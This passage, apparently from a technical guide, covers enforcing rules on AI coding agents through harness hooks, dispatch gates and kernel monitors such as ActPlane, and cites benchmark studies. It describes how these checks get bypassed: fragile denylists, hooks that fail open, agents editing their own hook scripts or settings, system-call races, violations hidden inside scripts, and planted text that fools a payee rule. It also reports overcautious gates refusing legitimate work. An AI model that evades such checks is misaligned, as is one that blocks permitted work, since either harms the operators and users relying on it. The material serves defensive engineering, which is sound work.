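A check that approved the model's exact text would have approved a command that never ran. `./release.sh 2.4.1` is too simple to be affected, but a long commit message with backslashes could be. Yang and colleagues propose passing the command through a channel that the intermediate program does not parse, such as a file that the shell loads, and refusing any command that no channel can carry intact. Their tool recovered 79.2% of the benchmark failures in which a call had changed.

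### Edits without a tool call

Harnesses such as Aider apply edits straight from the model's reply, so the check has to run after the harness extracts the edits and before it writes them.

The harness's own parser should produce a list of files and changes, the check should examine that list with its paths resolved, and the harness should then apply the changes in that same list. A separate filter that searches the reply for protected file names is a second parser, and it may miss an edit that the harness finds. If the harness has no place for a check between parsing and writing, the operator has to modify the harness or restrict its file access from outside.

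Aider can also run a command in a different interpreter from the one it was written for. Yang and colleagues found that Aider prompts the model for Bash commands but runs them with the system's default shell, which on some Linux machines is a simpler program called dash. Five of the 89 reference solutions in a benchmark of terminal tasks stopped with an error under dash.

### Filters that are themselves models

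LangChain, which develops a framework for building agents, distinguishes rule-based filters from filters that use a model. Rule-based filters are fast and predictable, while model-based filters may catch problems that no rule describes. But a model-based filter's result can depend on how the action is written.

In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) gave eleven model-based guards the same actions written as JSON calls, Python calls and shell commands. They generated the alternatives with code and parsed them back to confirm that only the format had changed. Error rates for the guards based on leading general-purpose models moved by no more than 3.4 percentage points. For four of the five specialised guards, the shell version raised the share of harmless actions they blocked on one benchmark by 21 to 47 points. TS-Guard, for example, went from blocking 7.8% to blocking 29%.

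A 40-line parser removed the effect by restoring the original call before the guard received it. This worked because the researchers had made every rewritten call reversible. The parser would not recover a simple call from an arbitrary script, so anyone buying a guard for a coding agent should test the guard on the commands that agent writes.

The agent's stated reasons also affected the guards' verdicts. Without them, the share of harmless actions that Claude Sonnet 5 blocked fell by 3.2 points, apparently because the agent's explanation had repeated an injected instruction. The share that AgentDoG, another guard, blocked rose by 11.9 points. The reasons can help a guard recognise an attack, but anyone who can influence the agent can also influence its explanation. It therefore seems safer for a guard to use the explanation as grounds for blocking an action than as grounds for allowing it.

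### When guardrails run

Agent frameworks usually call these checks guardrails, but guardrails don't all run at the same point. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes the Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, which has separate checks on the user's input, the final output and individual tools. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* explains how to add its NeMo Guardrails to agents built with LangChain. LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* describes a gateway that can check a remote tool call at three different times, and docs.rs' *adk-guardrail* documents a smaller library whose content checks run alongside the agent.

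| Check | What it receives | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK input guardrail | The user's input to the first agent | Alongside the model and its tools by default; before them if set to block |
| Agents SDK tool guardrail | One function call, then its result | Before and after the tool runs |
| Agents SDK output guardrail | The last agent's final output | After the tool calls that led to it |
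| NeMo output rail | Each response from the model | After the model call and before its tools run |
| LiteLLM gateway guardrail | An MCP call or its result | Before, during or after the call, depending on the mode |
| adk-guardrail content check | User messages and model responses, but no tool calls | Alongside the agent |

A NeMo output rail can therefore stop a tool call, but an Agents SDK output guardrail runs too late to do so, despite the similar name.

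Parallel checks have a similar problem. OpenAI warns that tools may already have run by the time a parallel input guardrail triggers. This may be acceptable for a filter that keeps a chatbot on topic, but a check meant to prevent side effects has to finish before the tool starts. In the Agents SDK, setting `runInParallel: false` makes the guardrail finish first. Even then, an input guardrail examines the user's request, not the calls the model later proposes.

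The SDK's tool guardrails run at the right time but do not cover every tool. They apply to functions the developer has defined, but not to the built-in shell and patch tools or tools that OpenAI hosts, so `./release.sh 2.4.1` would bypass them if the agent used the built-in shell. OpenAI's sample tool guardrail also parses the argument string itself, so a developer who copies it should confirm that the tool uses the same parser. For workflows with several agents, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, because input and output guardrails run only at the start and end of the workflow.

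## Checking the call when the harness dispatches it

At dispatch, the harness has parsed the model's output into a tool name and arguments but has not started the tool. Claude Code, Pi and OpenAI's Agents SDK all let an operator run a check at this point. The check can refuse one call, tell the model why and let the session continue. How much protection it gives depends on what happens when the check itself fails, and on whether the arguments describe the action well enough to judge it.

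### From the call to a decision

Suppose a company freezes releases for a week, and an operator wants Claude Code to refuse `./release.sh` until the freeze ends. The operator writes a short script that checks the date and registers it as a hook in a settings file. Anthropic describes what happens when the model then calls the shell tool:

1. **The event fires.** After the model has written the arguments and before the tool runs, Claude Code raises an event named `PreToolUse`.
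2. **A matcher selects the hook.** The matcher is a pattern for the tool's name, here `Bash`. An optional condition tests the arguments too, so that the script starts only for commands that call `./release.sh`.
3. **The handler receives the call.** The handler is the code that makes the decision. It can be a script, a web service, a tool on an MCP server or another model. Claude Code sends it the tool name, the full arguments, the working directory, the session's identifier and the current permission mode.
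4. **The handler answers.** It sets an exit code or prints a small JSON object.
5. **Claude Code combines the answers and acts.** If several hooks match, they run in parallel and all of them finish. The strictest answer wins.

| Answer | Effect on the call |
|---|---|
| Deny, or exit code 2 | Claude Code cancels the call and gives the model the reason |
| Defer | In non-interactive runs, the turn ends and the call waits until another program resumes the session |
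| Ask | The user sees a permission prompt |
| Allow | Claude Code skips the usual prompt, though other rules can still stop the call |
| Exit code 0 and no output | The hook has made no decision, and the normal permission process continues |

In the example, the script would deny the call with a reason such as "releases are frozen until Friday", which the model could pass on to the user. Outside the freeze, the script would exit silently. Exiting silently does not approve the call, so an operator can write one small hook for each rule, and no hook has to check the whole call.

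### Errors and timeouts

By default, a hook that breaks does not stop the call. Only exit code 2 blocks it. Exit code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, normally produces an error notice in the transcript, but the command still runs. The same happens if the script is missing, a web service returns an error, or the hook reaches its time limit, which is ten minutes for most handler types. A freeze hook with a mistyped path would therefore let every release through.

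Since version 2.1.295, operators can set a script or web hook's `onFailure` option to `block`, which makes these failures block the call. Anthropic suggests testing the option by asking Claude to run a harmless command while the script is missing. Whether a failed check should stop work is a policy question that the operator should decide deliberately.

Some faults produce no error notice. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* gives the example of a shell profile that prints a greeting before the hook's JSON. Claude Code then treats the whole output as plain text and ignores the decision, and the transcript shows no error because the hook exited normally. Putting the decision in the wrong part of the JSON object has the same result. If a hook starts a background process to make the decision and then exits, a denial may arrive after Claude Code has stopped reading.

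Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, handles timeouts differently. Its hooks are functions in the developer's own program, and if one exceeds its time limit, the tool call does not run. Anyone who moves a policy between the two should retest its timeout behaviour.

### Permission rules, sub-agents and remote tools

Claude Code also has permission rules, which allow, deny or require a prompt for particular tools and arguments. Hooks run before Claude Code checks the permission mode, so a hook's denial holds even in the mode that skips permission prompts. A hook's approval does not override rules that deny a call or require a prompt, so a hook in a settings file can only tighten the rules.

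Only a mod can override a hook's denial. A mod is JavaScript that a plugin can include, and it runs inside Claude Code's own process. According to Anthropic, a mod can approve a call that a hook blocked if the machine has no centrally managed settings or tool-server file and the session does not use a company login. An operator who relies on hooks on unmanaged machines therefore also has to review the installed mods.

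Hooks from settings files and plugins also run inside sub-agents. The hook input then includes the sub-agent's identifier, so a policy can apply stricter rules to the sub-agent than to the main agent. A hook defined in a sub-agent's own file runs only while that sub-agent is active.

Calls to MCP tools raise the same event as calls to built-in tools, whether the server is local or remote. An MCP tool's name includes its server's name, but a pattern with only the server's prefix matches nothing unless it ends in a wildcard. If a plugin supplies the server, the tool's name also includes the plugin's name, so a pattern written for the plain server name never matches. Anthropic recommends basing trust decisions on a separate field that records where the server's definition came from, because the name alone is a poor guide.

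A Claude Code matcher can also select nearly any built-in tool. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, tool guardrails don't run on the built-in shell, so the same release freeze would not stop `./release.sh`.

### Why matching a command's text is weak

A file-editing call contains a path, and Claude Code makes that path absolute before any hook receives it. A shell call contains the text of a short program. The shell still has to expand variables, run nested commands and find the file each program name refers to. The result of a check that searches the text can therefore only be a prediction of what the shell will do.

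A wrong prediction can make the check refuse a harmless call or allow a harmful one. A sample hook from Anthropic runs a script that searches the command for `rm -rf`, the usual way to delete a directory and everything in it. A condition starts the script only for `rm` commands. Without that condition, the script would also refuse a harmless commit whose message mentions `rm -rf`. With or without it, the hook would allow a call that runs a separate script to delete the same directory, if the call itself doesn't contain `rm -rf`.

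Denylists, or lists of forbidden commands, are inherently vulnerable to bypasses because their authors have to anticipate every way of writing each forbidden action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 denylists from GitHub were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. These results come from ShellSieve, a pipeline in which a language model proposes bypasses and a sandbox tests them.

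Claude Code's own condition filter does more than search a command's text. It removes variable assignments from the start of a command, splits compound commands into their parts and examines commands nested inside others. If it can't determine what a command will run, it starts the hook anyway, which is safer than skipping it. Anthropic still describes the filter as best-effort and recommends permission rules for a firm allow or deny.

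Permission rules have limits too. A deny rule for edits to a file also blocks some shell commands that would change it, but Anthropic acknowledges that other commands can still do so, and points to the sandbox to limit what commands can write.

### Typed tools, allowlists and parsed arguments

The best remedy is to present the action as a call to a typed tool instead of as shell text. A typed tool has a fixed purpose and named arguments, such as a `publish` tool that takes a package and a version. A check can then compare the version with the approved one and the package with a list, without interpreting shell syntax.

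The tool's own code should also avoid the shell, which it can do by starting the upload program directly with a list of arguments. Claude Code offers this option for hook commands. When the operator supplies a separate argument list, special characters pass through as ordinary text. As with publishing through a remote server, the agent must have no other way to use the publishing credential.

Where the agent does need a shell, an allowlist is safer than a denylist because its omissions are easier to notice. If someone leaves a command off an allowlist, legitimate work stops and a user complains, whereas a command missing from a denylist will run, perhaps without anyone noticing.

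However, an allowlist entry permits everything the command can do. An entry for `./release.sh` permits whatever the script contains when it runs, and an entry for a build tool permits whatever programs its configuration specifies. If the agent can edit the allowed program or its configuration, the entry permits almost anything. Entries work best for programs with a narrow function and arguments that the check can restrict.

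A check that has to read shell commands should parse them into programs and arguments using the grammar of the shell that will run them, and refuse anything it cannot parse. This prevents mistakes about where one command ends and the next begins, but a script's contents still need a check closer to the operating system.

### Evidence that dispatch checks help

The clearest measurement comes from *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), which used the airline section of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The airline's policy forbids some cancellations and changes, but the tools carry out any request with valid arguments. In 78% of the failures of gpt-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive model, the database ended up in the wrong state and no tool reported an error.

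The researchers added four checks, which they call gates. Each is a short function that takes the tool name, the arguments and the current database, and returns allow or reject. It contains no language model and cannot change the database. One gate blocks cancellations that the fare rules forbid, another covers baggage, a third prevents changes to the number of passengers, and the last requires the agent to read a record before changing it. When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

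Over 50 tasks with five runs each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with fresh random seeds and 15 runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The estimated chance that a task would succeed five times in a row rose even more, from 8% to 26%.

Most of the improvement came from tasks where a gate rejected something. Success on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 was small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the gates caused the gain, because a general change in the agent's behaviour would have affected both groups.

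The gates differed greatly in quality:

| Gate | Calls rejected | Rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% |

A rejection counted as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections, even though its code gave the same answer every time. Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate. That seems plausible given its record, but removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, so the gates' separate contributions are less certain than their combined effect.

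The cancellation gate was most useful in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them, because the gate checked the booking in the database instead of relying on what the customer said. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. A gate can guarantee that a forbidden change does not happen, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task.

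Gates did not help where the tools already enforced their own rules. In the benchmark's retail section, success fell from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them. The drop could be due to chance, and the researchers attribute it largely to an error in one gate. An operator who controls a tool's code should therefore put the rule in the tool, where it also covers calls from other programs.

A newer model, gpt-5.2, also attempted forbidden changes, and the gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers ran that test only once. They wrote and tested the rules on the same set of tasks, and they did not try stating the rules more forcefully in the model's prompt. Some of the gain may also come from the explanations that accompany each refusal. The result is strong evidence for this airline and these rules, but only suggestive for other settings.

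For deliberate attacks, Rashidi cites the Open Agent Passport, which applies a fixed policy before each tool call. Its developers report that a strict policy reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%, assuming that nobody has compromised the enforcement software. A policy that refused every call would also score 0%, so to judge the system, an operator would need to know how much legitimate work the strict policy stopped.

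### What a gate can enforce from past and present calls

Many rules, such as "Never publish unless the tests have passed," depend on what happened earlier, so a hook that receives only the current call cannot apply them. Claude Code gives hooks the location of the session's transcript, but Anthropic warns that the file may lag behind the conversation. A separate record kept by the operator is safer. A second hook, which runs after a tool succeeds, could record that the test command passed, and any later change to the code would clear that entry. The publishing hook would then check the record.

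Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules such a gate can enforce in principle. In the basic model, the gate has a record of the actions that have taken effect, receives one proposed action and either allows or blocks it. To succeed, the gate must prevent every forbidden sequence from taking effect and never interfere with a sequence that obeys the rule.

A gate can meet both requirements only for what theorists call safety properties, which are rules where every violation happens at an identifiable moment and can't be repaired afterward. Examples of such violations are publishing before the tests pass, sending a message after the user has withdrawn permission, and exceeding a daily limit on transfers to one recipient. The gate also needs enough memory to tell whether the sequence so far is still acceptable. If it has that memory, it can apply the rule with the same intercept,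 evaluate and commit cycle that Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe.

The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" falls outside this class, because the gate must decide on the payment before the confirmation happens. If the gate allows the payment, the agent might never confirm it, and the gate cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have complied. Letting the gate rewrite actions does not solve the problem.

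Such a rule needs a different design. The operator could require the confirmation before the payment, which a gate can enforce, or combine the two steps in a single tool. To enforce "tell customers after each new version", the operator could provide a `publish` tool that releases the version and sends the notice.

Ray's result depends on the gate receiving correct answers to the factual questions in the rule. Checking a transfer limit takes only addition and a reliable clock, but enforcing a ban on emailing personal data requires recognising personal data, usually with a language model that makes mistakes. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 instructions from a benchmark. When he calibrated their thresholds to miss no more than 5% of violations, the resulting thresholds made every judge block everything. A judge might do better in practice, because the test used short instructions without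 the context of a real tool call, but a low miss rate would still mean blocking some permitted actions.

Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. A language with counters that only rise, each compared with a fixed limit, avoids this problem and can still express spending caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions. The restriction seems worthwhile for most operators, because it lets them check a policy for rules that never take effect.

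#### History in recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) used recorded agent runs to test rules about what happened earlier in a run. The recordings came mainly from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless individually.

Two banking runs show why history helps. In both, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the account's history. In the attack, the recipient's account number appears only in the text of an email. The final call looks ordinary in each case, and only the earlier results distinguish them. The researchers' rule is

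transfer(*p*) → ◆ known_payee(*p*)

where ◆ means "at some earlier point". A transfer to *p* is acceptable only if *p* has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. They compared this rule, and a similar one for email, with rules that flag every action of the same type.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
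| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing message or shared file | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to someone outside the directory | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Using history removed nearly half of the false alarms on transfers and modestly reduced detection. This comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs, but the benefit also appeared in 700 such runs from many models. Even so, flagging 24% of legitimate sessions is too much for automatic blocking, though it might be acceptable for deciding when to ask the user.

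A broader set of five rules, which required prior approval for risky types of action, flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, along with 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. Those rules barely used history, because the recordings contained almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and so cannot approve a proposed action. The recordings also had no timestamps, so the rules could not use conditions such as "approved within the last day".

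The shortage comes from these attack collections. In 52.5% of recorded runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline benchmark, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. Kekatos and colleagues propose that harnesses record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the identifier of any approval and how much to trust the data's source. An operator who wants rules that depend on earlier events should start by collecting those fields.

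An attacker can also target the record. The researchers added one line to what the agent had read, formatted so that the rule treated the attacker's account as a known payee. The rule then passed 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the email runs that it had previously flagged. The fix is to accept a payee only from the reply to a lookup the agent actually made, rather than from any text in the right format. With that change, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The fix still assumes the lookup tool returns trustworthy data.

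#### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Kekatos and colleagues replayed old recordings, so no agent reacted to a refusal. A live agent may retry, choose another route or give up. Ray shows that two systems can behave identically without a gate, and so be indistinguishable in ungated recordings, but respond differently to the first block. One may stop safely while the other proposes a new violation.

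He then ran a small local agent on 949 tasks with a model-based gate in place. One gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more permissive gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance.

In a paired test on 389 tasks, the permissive gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate in place. Ordinary variation between runs might account for some of those 22. Tests of a gate should therefore run the agent and count completed tasks as well as blocked attacks.

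### How a dispatch hook goes wrong

Most failures of a dispatch hook are mundane, and several look exactly like a quiet day.

| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The matcher misses a tool | The tool appears in the transcript but not in the hook's log | Match every tool and refuse unfamiliar names |
| The action involves no tool call | A file's contents or a change appears with no matching call | Use a deny rule, or a check below the harness |
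| The hook crashes or times out | An error notice, followed by the tool's normal result | Set failures to block |
| Claude Code ignores the hook's answer | Usually only an entry in the debug log | Test with a call that the hook must refuse |
| The agent edits the hook or its settings | The hook's file changes, or its log stops mid-session | Keep both where the agent cannot write |
| The rule is wrong | Repeated refusals of legitimate work | Review a sample of refusals |

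Hooks often miss tools because products change. On Windows, Claude Code can run commands through a separate PowerShell tool. If the machine lacks Git Bash, there is no Bash tool, and a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs. Claude Code also has a Monitor tool that starts shell commands, and hooks for `Bash` have covered those commands only since version 2.1.314. A hook that matches every tool and permits only the names on its own list would refuse a new tool until someone reviewed it.

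Even a correct matcher can fail on the details of an argument. Windows file paths contain backslashes, so a rule that searches for `/src/` doesn't match them and the edit proceeds. The script should convert the separators before it compares paths.

Some actions never reach dispatch. When a user mentions a file with the `@` sign, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents into the prompt without calling the reading tool, so a hook on that tool does not run. A deny rule for the file covers this case. Rashidi describes a startup flaw, now fixed, in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 that could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. A dispatch hook would not have caught it because no tool call was involved.

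The most serious fault in a hook is that the agent can change it. Claude Code normally picks up edits to its settings files during a session, and those files can also turn hooks off. Anthropic explains that a `ConfigChange` hook can log such an edit or stop it from taking effect. Hooks in administrator-managed settings are safer because project and user settings cannot disable them. The administrator can also exclude hooks from other sources.

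Even when the settings are protected, an agent may still be able to edit the hook script they point to. Many of Anthropic's samples keep hook scripts inside the project, where a coding agent usually has permission to write, and the `ConfigChange` event covers settings and skills but not those scripts. An operator should store the script and any record it relies on, such as the note that the tests passed, where the agent cannot modify them through its file tools or the shell.

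Toyoda and colleagues' test, a call that the policy must refuse, also works for hooks. Running it at the start of each session and after every update would expose a missing script, a broken matcher or an ignored answer before the agent proposes a real release.

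## Checking system calls in the sandbox and the kernel

After a dispatch hook approves `release.sh`, controlling what the script does requires checking its system calls. These checks can cover the programs an action runs, the files it uses and the connections it makes, whether it began in the shell tool, a build plugin or a file the agent wrote earlier.

During the release, a monitor at this level might record a test runner opening several hundred source files and exiting with code 0. It might then record git starting with the argument `commit`, followed by an upload client reading a file that contains a token and connecting to an address on port 443. The records don't include the tool's name or the user's condition that the tests must pass first.

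The monitor must also identify which records belong to the agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that does this by following the process tree. Argus starts with the agent's own process and adds each child as soon as the kernel creates it, so it leaves out the scheduler's nightly job.

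Even a single record can need interpretation. The policies in *ClawLess* (2026), another monitor for agents, refer to reading and writing files, but Linux spreads each of these over several system calls, and the permission a call needs can depend on its arguments. Some writes don't name a file. A shell may open `build.log` and pass the open file to a program as a number, called a descriptor, and the program's write then refers only to that number. Argus keeps a table of descriptors for each process to recover the name.

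### When each mechanism acts

Linux offers several places to put a check, and they differ in whether they can stop an operation before it happens.

| Mechanism | When it acts | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | Before the kernel begins the call | The call's number and the values in the processor's registers | Refuse the call, kill the process or pass the call to a supervisor |
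| Landlock | Before the operation | The file or network port, compared with fixed rules | Refuse |
| Linux Security Module (LSM) hook | Before the operation, once the kernel has identified its target | The file or address that the kernel is about to use | Refuse |
| eBPF tracepoint | At a fixed point, such as the start or end of a call | Details of the event | Record it or kill the process |

A process installs a seccomp filter on itself, and its children inherit the filter. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that a filter cannot follow pointers. For a file path, the register holds only the path's memory address, so the filter cannot read the path. A seccomp filter could therefore stop `release.sh` from making any connection, but it couldn't allow connections only to the package registry. System-call filtering is useful for blocking whole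 kinds of system call that the agent never needs, but the documentation says it is not a sandbox.

Landlock lets a program without administrator rights give up access to files and network ports. A harness could use it to start the shell tool with write access only to the project directory, and everything the shell starts would have the same limits. It is probably the simplest choice for limits that stay fixed throughout a session. But it doesn't keep track of earlier events. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Landlock and seccomp do not automatically express a rule such as "after reading this file, stay off the network". A fixed rule that allows writes to the project also allows changes to files that programs outside the sandbox may later trust.

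LSM hooks are points throughout the kernel's code, each just before a sensitive operation. Landlock uses these hooks. An operator with sufficient privileges can also attach an eBPF program to a hook to refuse the operation.

Tracepoints are for observation, so a program attached to one cannot refuse an operation. It can only kill the process with a signal, which may arrive too late. ActPlane runs its `block` rules at LSM hooks and its `kill` rules at tracepoints. A `kill` rule that responds to a file deletion acts after the file is gone, but one that responds to git starting usually acts in time, because git has not yet written the commit. ActPlane ran in tracepoint mode in Toyoda and colleagues' test, so a buyer should confirm that a product's refusals work on their own kernel.

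*ClawLess* attaches its monitor to the tracepoint where every system call begins. The monitor receives every call, but at that point any path argument is still in the process's memory, where the process can change it.

### The race in system-call wrappers

Security researchers ran into this problem long before AI agents. In 2003, Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls*, listed the mistakes that he and his colleagues had made while building Janus, a sandbox that wrapped system calls with its own check. One of them was a race over arguments in shared memory:

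1. A thread asks the kernel to open a file and supplies the address of the path in memory.
2. The wrapper reads the path, compares it with the policy and approves it.
3. Another thread or process that shares the memory changes the path.
4. The kernel reads the path for itself and opens a file that nobody approved.

*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) traced the fault to the wrapper and the kernel reading an argument separately. Numbers passed in registers are safe because both use the same copy, but paths, network addresses and command lines are vulnerable. Watson defeated checks in all three wrapper systems he tried, and 16 of the 23 Unix wrappers supplied with one of them had at least one such fault. The race could also make the audit log record a harmless argument while the kernel used a different one.

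The race matters for agents because a prompt injection can lead an agent with a shell to run arbitrary code, including multithreaded code. Kashyap and colleagues include such code in their threat model.

Janus fixed the race by copying each argument into kernel memory and making the kernel use that copy. This took about a quarter of the code in its kernel module. Watson found that other repairs, such as making the process's memory read-only during the call, were incomplete or disrupted legitimate programs. He recommended building the check into the kernel where the kernel uses the argument, as LSM does. By the time an LSM hook runs, the kernel has copied the argument into memory that the process cannot write to. The hook checks that copy and the kernel uses it, so later changes to the process's memory have no effect.

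A path can point to a different file even if its text stays the same, because someone can redirect a symbolic link between the check and the use. Garfinkel describes three successive rules for handling links in Janus, each of which left a gap. An LSM hook on opening a file avoids the problem because it receives the file's inode, the kernel's record of the file, after the kernel has followed any links. Argus and ContractWarden both store their permissions by inode for this reason.

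Watson warns that checks inside the kernel can still contain races, particularly if they consult an outside program. Seccomp's supervisor option can reintroduce this kind of race. The supervisor is an ordinary program that can read the path from the process's memory. The kernel documentation advises it to copy all the arguments before deciding, so that it checks consistent values. But if the supervisor then lets the original call continue, the kernel reads the memory again, and the path may have changed. The interface also lets the supervisor open the file itself and pass the descriptor to the process, which is safer.

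Garfinkel also advises against keeping a second copy of the kernel's state. Janus kept its own record of each network socket's type, and its programmers overlooked one of the calls that could change the type. Several reviewers missed the mistake, and it went unnoticed for several years. Argus's descriptor table also duplicates kernel state, so an error there could attach a write to the wrong file in the log. Such an error should affect the blocking decisions less, because they use the kernel's own objects.

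### How ActPlane follows an agent's work

ActPlane (Zheng et al., June 2026) keeps a history of events in the kernel so that it can enforce rules about their order. The agent, which knows the project, translates its instructions into short rules. A compiler turns these rules into tables, which eBPF programs apply to process, file and network events.

Of the 1,361 behavioural rules that Zheng and colleagues found in instruction files, 607 (45%) concerned events that ActPlane can check. Another 38% concerned the contents of files, which a linter handles better.

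ActPlane tracks history with labels. It puts a label on the agent's process and copies the label to every program that process starts. A labelled process passes its labels to the files it writes, and any process that reads those files gets them too. For example, a program that has read a file of secrets carries that file's label, so a rule can refuse the connection if the program later tries to open one. In the kernel, ActPlane stores each object's labels as bits in a 64-bit number, so combining two sets of labels takes a single operation.

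Zheng and colleagues limit their safety guarantee to rules loaded before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions for itself and its sub-agents, but a checker in the kernel rejects any addition that would weaken an inherited rule. A compromised agent could therefore leave out its own rules without affecting the operator's rules.

### No commit without passing tests

For the release, suppose the project keeps its code in `src` and runs its tests with pytest. The operator could load this rule, adapted from one of the ActPlane examples, before the agent starts:

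```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tested-commits-only:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "src/**"
  because "Run pytest after your last edit, then commit again."
```

The first line labels the agent, and `release.sh` and everything it starts inherit the label. When the agent edits a file in `src`, any earlier test result becomes stale. If pytest then exits with code 0, the result is fresh and git may commit. If pytest fails, or if another edit follows, ActPlane kills git as it starts and gives the agent the reason stated in the last line. The rule applies both to a commit inside the script and to one the agent requests directly.

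A real project would probably need to adjust it, because many release scripts write the new version number into a source file between the tests and the commit. That write would make the test result stale, and ActPlane would kill a legitimate commit. The operator could change the version before the tests run or leave that file out of the pattern.

The rule is also easier to satisfy than the user's request. It can match only the program and one argument, so a successful run on a single test file satisfies it as well as a run of the full suite. A dedicated test program that runs everything, stored where the agent cannot edit it, would fix this. The rule also matches git by name, so it does not cover other programs that can write commits. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but note that other rules can still detect such a program's file writes and connections.

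### The test on 190 traces

Zheng and colleagues sampled 38 rules from 15 repositories. For each rule, an agent wrote five traces of realistic coding work, 190 in total. Two of the five complied with the rule, although they came close to breaking it or looked as if they did. The other three broke it:

- **Directly**, through a tool call.
- **Through a script**, which the agent wrote in one step and ran in another.
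- **In a hidden way**, where a harmless-looking command ran another file that contained the forbidden action.

The researchers replayed each trace and let a live agent continue for up to five more steps. They compared ActPlane with three checks on tool calls: a language model that judged each call, the kind of pattern matching that hooks use, and FIDES, which tracks how data moves between tools. They also ran ActPlane without its explanations. A language model then judged whether each system had handled the trace correctly.

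| System | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant traces wrongly flagged or stopped (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Model judging each call | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three tool-level checks detected 34% to 40%. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-level checks detected almost none of the hidden ones, because the calls they inspected, such as `./release.sh`, looked harmless.

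The overall averages therefore depend on the mix of traces. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect, and the sample included only rules that ActPlane's hooks can express. An agent that mostly makes direct calls to well-defined tools would gain much less. But the comparison shows that a check on system calls catches actions inside scripts that a check on tool calls misses.

#### Refusals with and without a reason

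Without its explanations, ActPlane detected 75.4% of violations, almost as many as the full version. But by the researchers' measure, the agent complied after only 31.4% of those detections, compared with 97.7% when it received an explanation.

When the kernel blocks an action, the agent usually sees only "operation not permitted". That could mean a rule forbids the action, the file has the wrong permissions, or the tool is broken. An agent trying to finish its task may repeat the command or look for another way to do the same thing. A message such as "Run pytest after your last edit" would tell it which step it missed. To deliver that message, the kernel reports which rule matched, a separate program finds the reason, and a hook in the harness passes it to the model. If the hook fails, the rule still applies, but the agent sees only the original error.

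The scoring exaggerates the contrast. Zheng and colleagues told the judge to count a violation as handled correctly if the agent became aware of it and might try to comply, even if it did nothing further. An agent with an unexplained error can hardly meet that standard. The 97.7% shows that nearly every agent received the message, but not how many went on to run the tests and commit properly. Some of the benefit is probably real, because an explained refusal gives the agent information it needs, but the experiment does not show how much.

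Ordinary programs can also misbehave when a system call is refused. Garfinkel found several that tried to give up administrator rights, ignored the failure, and kept running with those rights. Others retried a refused call forever. He advises allowing calls that reduce a program's privileges, or stopping the whole program if the policy cannot allow them.

#### False alarms and the judge

The 18 errors on compliant traces affected almost a quarter of those traces, which seems too many for daily use. Seventeen came from rules that were too broad. Without explanations, though, the same engine made only one such error, probably because the judge counted any visible warning as an error. About two-thirds of the clauses in the full set of 607 rules only issue warnings, so many of the 18 errors may have been mistaken warnings, which are less disruptive than killed commands.

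An agent translated the repositories' instructions into rules, so the results depend on its translations as well as on ActPlane's engine. After the agent saw the evidence from the 28 violations that ActPlane had mishandled and revised its rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of them correctly. The second test used the same traces, so it shows that the rules could be repaired but not that the revised rules would catch new violations.

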